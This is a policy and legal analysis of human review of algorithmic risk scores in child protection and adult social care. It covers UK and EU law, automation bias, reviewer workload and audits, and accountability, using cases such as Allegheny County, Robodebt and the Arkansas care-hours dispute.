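Article 22C no longer applies once a person is meaningfully involved, however much the tool influenced the outcome. If a supervisor reads a report carefully, cannot decide, and sends an investigator because the score is 19, the family has no right under Article 22C to learn about the score or to have another official look at the case, though it would have had both rights if the supervisor had followed the score without thinking.

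Most families would probably prefer a careful check before a decision to a right to complain afterwards. But even a conscientious reviewer can give a misleading score too much weight, and the family will find this harder to discover.

Article 21 still lets people object when a public authority uses their data for a public task. The authority must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue, as a child protection agency often will. Shoosmiths points out that someone has to consider the objection, though they may review the general practice rather than the individual decision.

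Public authorities also have a duty to consider equality, and they cannot delegate it. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that commercial secrecy did not excuse a police force from this duty, even though the supplier of its facial recognition software would not disclose enough for anyone to test it for bias. A council that buys a risk tool from a secretive supplier would have the same problem.

Samiul Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that an older rule of public law can fill part of the gap. (This is not the Aziz Huq whom Green cites.) The rule comes from a 1970s dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, but it had little time to select pupils, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The education secretary thought the plan unreasonable and ordered the council to go ahead with comprehensive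 schools.

Lord Diplock, one of the judges, considered whether the minister had asked the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not established whether the council could manage a reasonably satisfactory selection without them, so he had not informed himself adequately.

Huq would extend this duty to the software. If an AI system materially influences a decision, the authority should make reasonable inquiries into whether the system is suitable and reliable. The more it relies on the system, the further those inquiries should go. For example, before a council closes reports about families who have just moved to the area because their risk scores are low, it might have to find out how well the score works for such families.

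The duty is not very demanding. In a 2014 case about the remains of Richard III, the High Court held that an authority does not break the law merely because more inquiries would have been sensible. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI. Huq thinks it can work, because information about a tool's reliability matters more to a rational decision as officials rely more on the tool. The Court of Appeal added in 2019 that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information. That would favour a fuller inquiry in child protection.

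The Tameside duty has an advantage for low-risk outcomes because it does not depend on whether a decision is "significant" or solely automated, so it should cover closing a report as well as opening an investigation. But to enforce it, someone who knows about the closure still has to take the authority to court.

### The European rules

In the European Union, Article 22 of the GDPR still gives people a general right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are for explicit consent, contracts and decisions that the law authorises.

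In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice extended this right to some scores. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a bank refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could deny making a decision, and the bank could not explain the score.

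By the same reasoning, a company that sells risk scores to a care agency could itself be making the decisions if the agency's staff draw strongly on the scores. Neither the company nor the agency could avoid responsibility by blaming the other. Shoosmiths describes a wider principle in European case law that an organisation cannot escape responsibility by claiming it handled only the technical part. UK courts do not have to follow the ruling, but they do take account of European decisions on data protection.

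The court did not say how strong the influence has to be, although in the SCHUFA case a poor score led to refusal almost every time. An Austrian court has since listed practices that count against a finding of sole automation, including training advisers to assess people independently, keeping records and discussing the result with the person concerned. The ICO's list does not include discussing the result with the person, which would often reveal facts missing from the file.

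The woman in the SCHUFA case had asked for something and been refused. The ruling should therefore help an older person who is refused care because of a low score, but it does not settle whether a low score counts as a decision with a significant effect when it leads to a report about a child being closed.

The EU's AI Act adds rules about how companies build certain tools and how agencies use them. Article 14 requires people to be able to oversee any "high-risk" system. As Shoosmiths summarises it, the design must let overseers understand the system, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the results correctly, override them and stop the system safely. The supplier is responsible for most of this work.

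Whether a care tool is high-risk depends on its purpose. The Act's list includes AI that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. A model that scored older people for home care would probably qualify. A tool that only applied rules written by officials might not count as AI at all. Child protection is not on the list, so a tool that screened child protection reports would qualify only if a court or regulator regarded protection as a service and the score as a test of eligibility for it. The list also includes software that assesses someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime, but only if the police or another law enforcement body uses it.

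Article 14's oversight duty for high-risk systems applies whether or not a result leads to action, so it covers the people a system scores low as well as those it scores high. This would make the Act more useful than Article 22 for children with closed reports, if the tools used in their cases were clearly on the list of high-risk systems.

In January 2026, Shoosmiths gave the starting date as 2 August 2026 and said systems intended for public authorities would have until August 2030. Those dates may no longer hold, because the European Commission had already proposed a delay of up to sixteen months for the uses on this list.

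### Power to overrule and time to use it

A law can require meaningful involvement, but an agency has to create the conditions for it. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, lists twelve mistaken assumptions about human oversight. One is that a process stops being automated as soon as a person supervises it.

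The EDPS also warns that reviewers may be unable to use their formal powers. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, each with a different level of support. Advisers could override the category. But they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. An agency that wants real reviews has to give reviewers written authority to overrule automated decisions and make sure that nobody suffers for using it.

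Managers can also undermine a review even when the reviewer has the power to override the decision. Staff on Australia's Robodebt scheme could in theory stop wrong debt notices, but many approved them without a proper check because their targets rewarded volume. In experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests before fairness. A supervisor will probably close reports quickly if their manager praises short queues.

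People under time pressure are less likely to look for evidence against the computer's answer. The time a proper review needs can be estimated from two figures given earlier. Staff in Allegheny County make more than 80 screening decisions a day, and Douglas County's teams discussed each report for about 12 minutes:

80 × 12 minutes = 960 minutes = 16 hours

Reviewing every report would take one person 16 hours a day, so the office would need at least two full-time reviewers. A team meeting takes up every member's time, and Douglas County's teams had at least three members, so team review would take at least 48 hours of staff time a day.

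Reviewing only the highest-risk and lowest-risk cases takes much less work than reviewing every case. The table uses Allegheny's figures for 2019, when the high-risk protocol covered 24% of reports and the low-risk protocol covered 4%.

| Reports reviewed | Number a day | One reviewer | Team of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80 | 16 hours | 48 hours |
| High-risk protocol | 19 | 3.8 hours | 11.5 hours |
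| Low-risk protocol | 3 | 40 minutes | 1.9 hours |

These are rough estimates, because the two counties differ and the 12-minute discussion doesn't include the time spent gathering the records. Allegheny also widened its low-risk protocol in October 2019. But even if the protocol's share of reports has doubled since then, one person could review them all in about an hour and a quarter a day. A shortage of staff is therefore a poor reason to close these reports unread.

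For the most serious decisions, the EDPS suggests a second reviewer. The two can work one after the other, or at the same time without knowing each other's view. If either could overrule the tool and each independently caught 30% of its mistakes, together they would catch 51% (1 − 0.7²). If each also wrongly overturned 3% of its correct results, together they would overturn almost 6%. In practice, colleagues with the same training tend to miss the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

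### The facts of the case and the limits of the tool

A reviewer also needs to know what to check. The Dutch tax authority used a model to score applications for childcare benefit, and an official had to examine those with the highest scores by hand. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these officials received no information about why the model had given an application a high score. They could read the application but could not tell whether the score came from a missing document, a low income or the applicant's nationality. The Dutch government resigned that year over the wider scandal, in which the authorities had wrongly accused many families of fraud.

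Under the ICO draft, anyone who reviews an automated decision would get all the relevant data and original facts that the system used. For a child protection report, this should include the caller's own words and the records behind the score. A supervisor could then see, for example, that an alarming history belonged to a cousin who no longer lived in the house.

The reasons given for a score can mislead too. In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients, some with advice from a machine learning system. When the advice was wrong but came with a simple explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately. An explanation such as "many earlier reports" may sound convincing to a supervisor even when all those reports were unfounded.

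Staff therefore need to know where the tool tends to fail. Since 2010, the Basque Country has used a scale to predict severe violence by partners, and judges and police officers there often lacked the training to interpret its results. The EDPS recommends showing trainees real examples of a system's mistakes, because research has found that this can reduce automation bias. For a risk score, good examples would be a low score for a family that had just arrived from another state, and a high score for a teenager whose record was mostly about an older sibling.

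Like Green, the EDPS warns against using human oversight to make up for a bad tool. It adds that agencies that rely on reviewers this way may test their software less carefully.

### A first view, recorded before the score

People find it hard to judge a case independently once they have seen the system's answer. The EDPS suggests that reviewers record their own view before they see the system's, as doctors do in some hospitals that use AI to read scans. Douglas County's teams were supposed to do something similar.

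The recorded view also helps an agency measure automation bias, which an override rate cannot measure. In an invented example, two offices each review 1,000 reports, and both end up agreeing with the tool 95% of the time.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| First view matched the tool | 940 | 700 |
| First view differed, then changed to match | 10 | 250 |
| Final decision matched the tool | 950 | 950 |

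In Office A, reviewers switched to the tool's result in 10 of 60 disagreements (17%). In Office B, they switched in 250 of 300 (83%). Office A's reviewers mostly reach the same result as the tool by themselves, while Office B's defer to it. Some of those 250 changes may have been right, because seeing a score can lead a reviewer to notice a history they had overlooked. But a manager in Office B would have good reason to read a sample of those cases.

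Recording a view before seeing the automated score is not enough by itself. Earlier ICO guidance, quoted by Shoosmiths, states that human involvement should usually come after the automated result and relate to the actual outcome. The supervisor's first view does not influence the decision if the supervisor then sees the score and lets the default take effect without further thought.

### Reasons for agreeing

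In Allegheny County, supervisors must give a written reason only when they override a default. If they also had to give one when they accepted it, agreeing would no longer save them effort.

The ICO draft advises organisations to record how a person took part in each decision. A ticked box would show only that somebody was there, and a note saying "Agree, low risk" adds little because it repeats the label. A useful note includes something about the case that isn't in the score, for example that the teacher had spoken to the boy's grandmother and confirmed that he now eats with her every evening.

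Writing 80 notes a day at two minutes each would take 2 hours and 40 minutes. An office short of time could require notes only for high-risk and low-risk outcomes, which would mean 22 notes and about 45 minutes. Some staff will start pasting in the same sentence, but a manager can easily find the repetition.

### Test cases and audits of closed reports

Reviewers who rarely see a mistake stop looking for one. Airport security deals with this by using Threat Image Projection, software that occasionally adds a picture of a fake weapon to the X-ray of a bag and then shows the screener whether they spotted it.

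A care agency could do the same with invented reports that carry deliberately wrong scores, as long as staff were told the reports were invented before anyone contacted a family. The agency could then measure how often its reviewers catch mistakes, separately for high and low scores. Including invented reports with sensible scores would also show how often reviewers overturn a correct result. Reviewers may behave differently if they guess that a report is a test, so the invented reports would need to be as untidy as real ones.

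Test cases cannot show how many real children the agency has missed. To find that out, the agency has to review a sample of the reports it closed. Neither the ICO nor the EDPS regards sampling as a substitute for reviewing each case, because it comes too late for people already harmed and leaves out everyone the auditors did not pick.

Douglas County planned to check high-scoring reports that its teams wanted to close, and to later review low-scoring reports that the teams had sent for investigation. Neither check covered low-scoring reports that a team had closed. In those cases the team's decision matched the tool's score, but both could be wrong.

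An auditor of those closures should not see the score or the original decision. The auditor also needs to look beyond the file, because it will not contain facts that nobody recorded. They could ring the teacher or neighbour who made the report, and send somebody to visit only if the call raises new concerns. The agency should choose most of the sample at random and add some cases from families with little on file.

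The sample also has to be large enough. If 2% of closures were mistakes, auditors who checked 100 would have about a 13% chance of finding none (0.98¹⁰⁰). Even if they found no mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. In the eleven months that the Stanford researchers studied, Allegheny closed reports on 1,402 children under the low-risk protocol, and 3% of those would be 42 children.

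## Who answers when an automated decision goes wrong?

If an audit found that a county had wrongly closed the reports of 42 children, people would want to know who was responsible. They could mean any of four things by "responsible".

| Kind of accountability | What it covers | Who usually bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | The decision itself, however the authority reached it | The public authority |
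| Professional | How a registered practitioner did the job | The practitioner, and any manager who is also registered |
| Design and purchase | What the tool predicts, where the threshold is, whether anyone tested it | Managers and the supplier |
| Explaining and putting right | Telling the person what happened and repairing the harm | The public authority, often with the supplier's help |

One mistake can involve all four, and each can honestly point to a choice that someone else made. Suppose an English council copied Allegheny's low-risk default and closed a report about a hungry boy. The council had the legal duty to protect him, and the supervisor who let the default stand had professional standards to meet. A senior manager chose the cut-off, and a company built the model. The complaints team may later have to explain all this to the boy's grandmother.

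Staff in England are already unsure who is accountable for simpler software. Social Work England's *The emerging use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in social work* summarises research from 2025, which found that it was not always clear whether the social worker, the line manager or the software's maker was accountable for what AI produced. Most of that software was used to write or transcribe text. Eichler (2026), in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work*, describes interviews with 39 social workers at 17 councils, who disagreed widely about who was responsible for checking transcripts. A risk score will probably cause more confusion than a transcript, because a social worker who was in the room can at least tell when a transcript is wrong.

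### The council and the courts

A council keeps its legal duties when it buys software. Under the Children Act 1989, it must make enquiries if it has reasonable cause to suspect that a child is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm. A family that objects to what the council did or failed to do therefore brings its claim against the council, not the supervisor or the software company.

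In a judicial review, a court can cancel an unlawful decision and order the council to decide again. A family can base a claim on the data protection rules or on the Tameside duty to make reasonable inquiries. But the court examines how the council reached the decision, not whether it was the best one, and the family normally has three months at most to bring the claim.

Compensation is harder to get. In 2019, the Supreme Court rejected a negligence claim against Poole council by two brothers whose neighbours had harassed and abused them for years. It held that a council does not owe a child a duty of care merely because it is using its child protection powers. The child has to show that the council took on responsibility for them in some further way, which is difficult if the council closed the report without anyone reading it.

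A human rights claim may succeed where a negligence claim fails. In 2001, the European Court of Human Rights awarded compensation to four English siblings whom social services had left in severe neglect for more than four years. The authority had known about the neglect, and the court held that the authority had failed to protect the children from inhuman treatment.

Most people will find it easier to complain to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, which is free. The Ombudsman can recommend an apology, a payment, a fresh decision or a change of procedure. Councils can refuse but rarely do. The complainant has to identify a fault in the process, such as nobody having read the report, since the Ombudsman does not overturn a decision just because it disagrees with it.

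Ofsted, which inspects children's services in England, evaluates a provider's decisions and their effect on children, not the AI tool itself (Ofsted, 2025). It does not require inspectors to look for AI or expect them to understand how the software works. However, if a council uses AI to summarise child protection conferences, for example, inspectors may ask how the council makes sure the summaries are accurate.

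This approach makes sense for an inspector, who doesn't need to read code to ask how a council knows that the reports it closed were safe to close. But if nobody mentions the low-risk default, the inspector may never ask. Ofsted also acknowledges that it lacks the evidence to define good use of AI, so a council cannot get Ofsted's approval for its tool in advance.

### What England asks of employers and of social workers

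The Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), the government's joint guidance of 20 November, is mainly for councils, though its principles also apply to other organisations that provide social care. Practitioners have a separate quick guide. In the Department of Health and Social Care's announcement, Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker for children and families, placed the main responsibility for AI on employers: "Organisations must take responsibility for governing, implementing and supporting its use."

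The guidance is non-statutory, so ignoring it does not by itself break the law. A judge or the Ombudsman might still ask a council why it ignored the guidance.

*The Standards for employers of social workers in England* (2025), hosted by the Local Government Association, gives employers a second set of expectations. The 2025 revision added guidance on supporting social workers as digital tools take a larger role. Inspectors may use these standards, but employers mostly apply them to themselves.

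Social Work England's *Professional Standards* make each registered social worker accountable for the quality of their practice and the decisions they make. Social workers must draw on a range of appropriate sources, recognise possible bias and record how they reach decisions. The regulator can restrict, suspend or end the registration of someone who falls short, and a person cannot work as a social worker in England without registration.

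A supervisor who closes a report because the screen shows "low risk" would struggle to meet those requirements, since they call for a range of sources and the label is only one. The same standards give the supervisor some protection, because they require social workers to clarify who is accountable for delegated work, challenge systems and processes where necessary, and report unsafe practice in their organisation. If the supervisor has told a manager in writing that the queue is too long to read, the regulator would have to consider that too.

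Social Work England's *Professional standards guidance* (2020) adds a duty of candour, or openness when something goes wrong. The social worker should tell the person, explain what happened, offer a remedy where possible and help them make a complaint. A supervisor who has never learned which facts went into an automated score cannot explain that score to a family.

Emphasising workers' individual duties can also draw attention away from the employer's. SSSC's *Five key principles for the responsible use of AI* (2026), a guide from Scotland's social services regulator, tells workers, "AI is not responsible for your actions and decisions, you are." That is good advice for someone checking an AI-written letter, but it would be unfair to apply it to an assessor who cannot change a funding level.

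Islington Council's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Adult Social Care* (2026), a chapter in its staff procedures, requires human oversight and describes staff duties mostly by listing parts of the regulators' standards. It refers staff to local policy and, if they are in doubt, to their line manager. The chapter is accurate, but it covers what social workers must do in much more detail than what the council must do for them.

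Social Work England's *Exploring AI in social work practice* (2026) describes how regulators, senior social workers, academics and people who have used services debated whether detailed guidance on AI would undermine the principle that social workers are accountable for how they use it. A social worker who followed detailed instructions and still made a mistake could reasonably blame whoever wrote them. The participants also wanted regulation to state that AI should play no part in decisions about a person's care. Taken literally, that would rule out an automatic default for either high-risk or low-risk outcomes.

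For now, the duties on individuals carry a heavier personal penalty than those on councils. A social worker can lose their career over one badly checked report. A council that gives its reviewers too little time risks a poor inspection, a critical Ombudsman finding or a court case, but only if someone discovers the problem.

### Managers and suppliers

Managers choose the threshold, set the defaults and decide how many people review the results. If they are registered social workers, the professional standards apply to them too, whatever their role. A head of finance or technology is usually not registered and answers only to the employer.

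When the public is angry, managers can be held to account harshly and unfairly. Sharon Shoesmith ran children's services in Haringey, north London, when Peter Connelly, a toddler known to the council, died in 2007 after months of abuse. The children's secretary removed her from the post after a damning inspection, and the council dismissed her. In 2011, the Court of Appeal ruled that both had acted unlawfully because neither had given her a fair chance to respond, and one of the judges wrote that "accountability" was not synonymous with "heads must roll".

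That lesson applies to managers' own staff too. The Department for Education's *Expectations of leaders* asks managers to distinguish disciplinary problems from questions about fitness to practise, and to make it safe for staff to raise concerns and learn from errors. If staff get into trouble for reporting a suspicious score, they will quietly work around the score instead, as some of Allegheny's screeners seem to have done during the software fault.

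The supplier is the hardest party for a family to reach. The family has no contract with it and may not know its name. The council can use its own contract with the supplier to demand accuracy tests, access to the model, records of each version and help with explaining results. It has to ask for these before it signs, because a supplier has little reason to volunteer them later.

Many councils may not know what to ask for when they buy AI tools. Lepper (2026) reports in *Information watchdog to publish guidance for councils on procuring AI* that the data protection regulator was preparing guidance for them in June 2026. Blackmore (2026), a director of Social Work England, writes in *Innovation AI and social work practice* that her inbox is full of companies seeking endorsement for products that they say will solve every problem. She warns that tools trained on biased data could unfairly label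 people "high risk" or "low priority".

A revised Product Liability Directive will soon make suppliers easier to sue in the European Union. It treats software as a product and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It allows claims for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. Fear caused by an unneeded visit would rarely qualify, and a child injured after a low risk score would have to prove that a defect in the software caused the injury.

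### The moral crumple zone

With so many parties involved, blame tends to fall on the person closest to the harm. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares that person's position to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system takes the moral and legal blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it.

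One of her examples is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. When a light on the control panel went out, the operators thought the valve had closed, but the system had only sent the signal to close it. They then cut the flow of emergency cooling water. Early accounts stressed operator error, although the operators had acted on a misleading display that others had designed.

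Elish argues that people hold operators much more responsible than their control over the system justifies, not that operators never make mistakes. To test a case for this, one can compare what the operator could have changed with what others blame them for.

### Australia's dispute over the assessors' answers

In Australia, assessors enter the answers that determine an older person's funding level, but they cannot change the level. After press reports of "cruel" results, the health department said that the algorithm "relies on assessors documenting their advice" and that assessors play a critical role by using their clinical judgement to complete the tool. The Medical Republic took this to mean that a wrong result was the assessor's fault. It asked the department whether this interpretation was correct and had received no answer by its deadline.

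The department did not say so outright. HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn't replace assessors* (2026) reports that the minister, Sam Rae, had used almost the same words in parliament. He was answering the charge that software had replaced clinicians, so it was natural to reply that assessors still matter. But when people are complaining about results, saying that the results depend on assessors directs attention to the assessors.

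Some evidence also supports the department. One person who had worked as both an assessor and a delegate said on an online forum that some colleagues recorded information inaccurately and that this affected the outcome. In another post, a carer described two parents with similar impairments after strokes, one of whom got level 2 after a phone assessment while the other got level 7. Since the same rules apply to everybody, the assessors must have recorded the two parents differently. The parents' needs may have differed more than the carer thought, or the assessor may have missed something over the phone.

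But assessors control only one of the ways in which a result can go wrong.

| What goes wrong | Who could prevent it | Who could correct it before care starts |
|---|---|---|
| The assessor records a wrong answer | The assessor | The assessor, by amending the answer |
| The answers are right, but the rules give a disease too little weight | The department | No assessor or delegate |
| The tool does not ask about something important | The department | No assessor or delegate |

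Monique Ryan, the independent MP who had challenged Rae, replied that the input might be right while the output was "entirely wrong". She was describing the second row, a problem that better assessors cannot fix.

Figures from one provider suggest that the change in the rules is more likely than careless answers to be the main cause of failed requests. Adrian Morgan of Flexi Care said that 37% of requests for a higher level had failed since the new system began, compared with almost none before, according to HelloCare. Assessors are unlikely to have become so much worse on a single day. The figure does not show whether the new rules are too strict.

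The assessor on the forum also said that training in May 2025 had promised an override. The government had decided to remove it about a year earlier. If the account is accurate, the department was still promising people a power that it knew they would not have.

The assessors were therefore in a moral crumple zone, at least in public argument. Families met them, not the officials who wrote the rules, and the department stressed the assessors' part in its defence. But the Commonwealth Ombudsman held the department formally responsible, with a finding of unreasonable administration in October 2026.

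Removing the override also gave assessors an excuse. They can accurately tell an angry relative that "the algorithm decided", and this answer protects an assessor who recorded something wrongly. One assessor described adjusting the answers to get clients a better result. This leaves a record that later reviewers cannot trust, and if they discover the changes, that assessor will be blamed.

### Arkansas and the cut in care hours

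Arkansas had a similar dispute a decade earlier, and it reached the courts. The state pays for carers to help disabled people on low incomes live at home. Until 2016, nurses assessed each person and used their judgement to set the weekly hours. The state then switched to an algorithm that sorted people into groups by their assessment answers, with a fixed allowance of hours for each group.

Many people lost hours of care although their condition had not improved. *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (Lecher, 2018) describes Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy whose care fell from 56 hours a week to 32. She needed help to get out of bed, use the toilet and eat. The nurse who assessed her could not restore the hours.

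Some of the cuts came from mistakes. The company that installed the software used a version that did not properly account for diabetes. The system also coded cerebral palsy wrongly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few. These faults emerged after Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, challenged the system. The people affected could hardly have found the faults alone, since all they had was a new total of hours.

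The nurses could not explain the total either. The fullest explanation came from Brant Fries, a University of Michigan professor who had helped to develop the method but had not assessed anyone in Arkansas. When Lecher asked him whether somebody should explain such algorithms to the people they affect, he agreed that it was probably something "we should do". The state owed these people an explanation, but an academic in another state and a software company had the knowledge needed to give it.

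Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and others sued the Arkansas Department of Human Services. A judge temporarily stopped the state from using the algorithm on them, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order in November 2017. In May 2018, the judge ruled the new system invalid and barred the state from using it until the state had adopted the rule properly.

The court ruled on procedural grounds. Arkansas law required the department to notify the public of a new rule and allow comments, and the department had not made clear in its notice that an algorithm would replace the nurses' discretion. The court did not hold that the algorithm was inaccurate or that everyone has a right to a nurse's judgement, so the state could in principle have brought the same method back after a proper consultation.

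This was still a substantial result. The order applied to the department, which had chosen the system, and not to the nurses. It stopped the cuts for everyone affected, whereas an individual appeal could at best have restored one person's hours. Because the order rested on a procedural ground, the claimants also didn't have to prove how often the algorithm was wrong, which would have been very hard when they had never seen its rules.

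### Robodebt and the officials at the top

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, spread a person's yearly income evenly across the year and demanded repayment of benefits on that basis. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits during the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including while unemployed. The person then had to prove that the debt was wrong.

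The royal commission that reported in 2023 placed the main responsibility on the ministers and senior officials who had started the scheme or kept it going despite legal advice that averaging income in this way needed a change in the law. It found that Scott Morrison, the social services minister when the scheme began, had allowed the cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejected. It praised Colleen Taylor, a junior compliance officer who had warned her superiors that the debts were wrong.

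The consequences for officials were slow and modest. In 2024, five years after the scheme ended, the Australian Public Service Commission found that twelve current and former officials had broken the code of conduct a total of 97 times, but it had no power to punish those who had already left.

### An unneeded visit after a high score

Suppose an English council adopts both of Allegheny's defaults and receives the teacher's report about the hungry six-year-old. The software marks it for investigation because of his older sister's score of 19. An investigator visits, questions both children and learns that the washing machine is broken and a benefit payment is late. The mother loses a day's pay, and her neighbours now know that social services came.

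The supervisor officially made the decision, but may only have left the default unchanged. The manager who set the threshold at 18 made the visit likely, as did the developers who chose to give the household the score of its highest-scoring child. The file contains the teacher's words, the label and the supervisor's username, but no reason for accepting the default.

The mother can complain because she knows the visit took place. She can request her file and learn that the score belonged to her daughter. She can then take her complaint to the council, the Ombudsman and the data protection regulator. If the council opened a formal child protection enquiry, she could also ask a court to decide whether the council had reasonable cause to suspect harm. In 2013, the High Court ruled against Haringey council for starting such an enquiry about a couple's child without first properly assessing whether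 it had grounds.

The council can reasonably say that a justified investigation may still find nothing. That answer would be stronger if the file showed that the supervisor had considered this boy's own situation, not only his sister's history.

If the mother wins her complaint, she will probably get an apology, an explanation and perhaps a small payment. She can have false information corrected, but the visit stays on record because a teacher did make a report and an investigator did come. To stop the report from raising the family's next score, the council would have to exclude unfounded reports from the model. A complaints officer cannot order this change, which may require the supplier to rebuild the model.

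### A child injured after a low score

Now suppose the boy is eight and new to the area, and the highest score in the household is 3. The software closes the report. Four months later, he is in hospital because his mother's boyfriend has seriously injured him.

A manager had decided to close all reports of a certain kind, and the supervisor did not intervene, so nobody made a decision about this boy in particular. The file holds a few lines from the call, the words "low risk" and the time of closure, but no investigator's account of his home. A council looking into its worst mistake would therefore have less on file than it had after the needless visit.

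The boy and his mother are unlikely to complain, but a grandparent could complain for him if they learned about the teacher's report. The teacher can report him again, but the Ombudsman mainly takes complaints from people who have suffered an injustice or who represent someone who has.

If the council knows or suspects that abuse or neglect caused serious injuries, it must notify a national panel, normally within five working days, even if nobody has complained. The council, the health service and the police then carry out a rapid review, during which they should find the closed report. These reviews exist to improve services and do not assign blame. No review begins if doctors wrongly conclude that the injuries were accidental.

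The boy would probably have to rely on a human rights claim to get compensation. A court would ask whether the council knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to him. The council might point to the low score, but it also had the teacher's report, and it should not be able to plead ignorance of that report when its own process meant that nobody read it. The harder problem for the boy is that a report of hunger and dirty clothes may not have revealed a risk of violence.

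His position in the United States would be weaker still. *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) concerned Joshua DeShaney, a four-year-old whose father beat him until he had permanent brain damage. The county had received repeated reports about the father. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution generally does not require the state to protect a child from a parent when the child is not in its custody. The lawsuit against Allegheny over abuse by a foster father has a stronger legal basis because the authorities had placed the child in care.

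### How a required review moves the blame

If the council had required a supervisor to assess both reports before acting, each file would record who made the decision and why. The mother could dispute the reason. In the low-risk case, the rapid review team could see what the supervisor had known about the boy, and whether a phone call to the teacher would have revealed more. The supervisor's note might be the only evidence that anyone had considered him. Social Work England could also examine the decision.

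The same requirement can shift responsibility without improving any decisions. In the invented example below, 20 of 1,000 reports marked low risk should not be closed. A careful reviewer catches 30% of these mistakes, and a reviewer with half a minute per report catches 5%.

| | No review | Careful review | Half-minute sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken closures prevented | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Mistaken closures that remain | 20 | 14 | 19 |
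| Of these, closures with a supervisor's name on them | 0 | 14 | 19 |

With no review, the manager who set the threshold has to answer for all 20 mistakes. The half-minute sign-off protects one more child, but it also puts a supervisor's name on the other 19 mistakes, which the supervisor had almost no chance of noticing. The supervisor becomes the crumple zone, and the review becomes the cover for a flawed tool that Green describes.

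Even careful reviewers signed off on 14 mistakes. To judge them fairly, a regulator would ask what a competent colleague could have found in the same file, with the same powers and in the same time. The regulator can do this only if the council records who approved the threshold, which version of the tool was running, how many reports the supervisor had that day and what was on the screen. A supervisor with half a minute for each report should also tell a manager about the problem in writing. If the manager does nothing and a child is hurt, investigators can then consider the manager's responsibility as well as the supervisor's.
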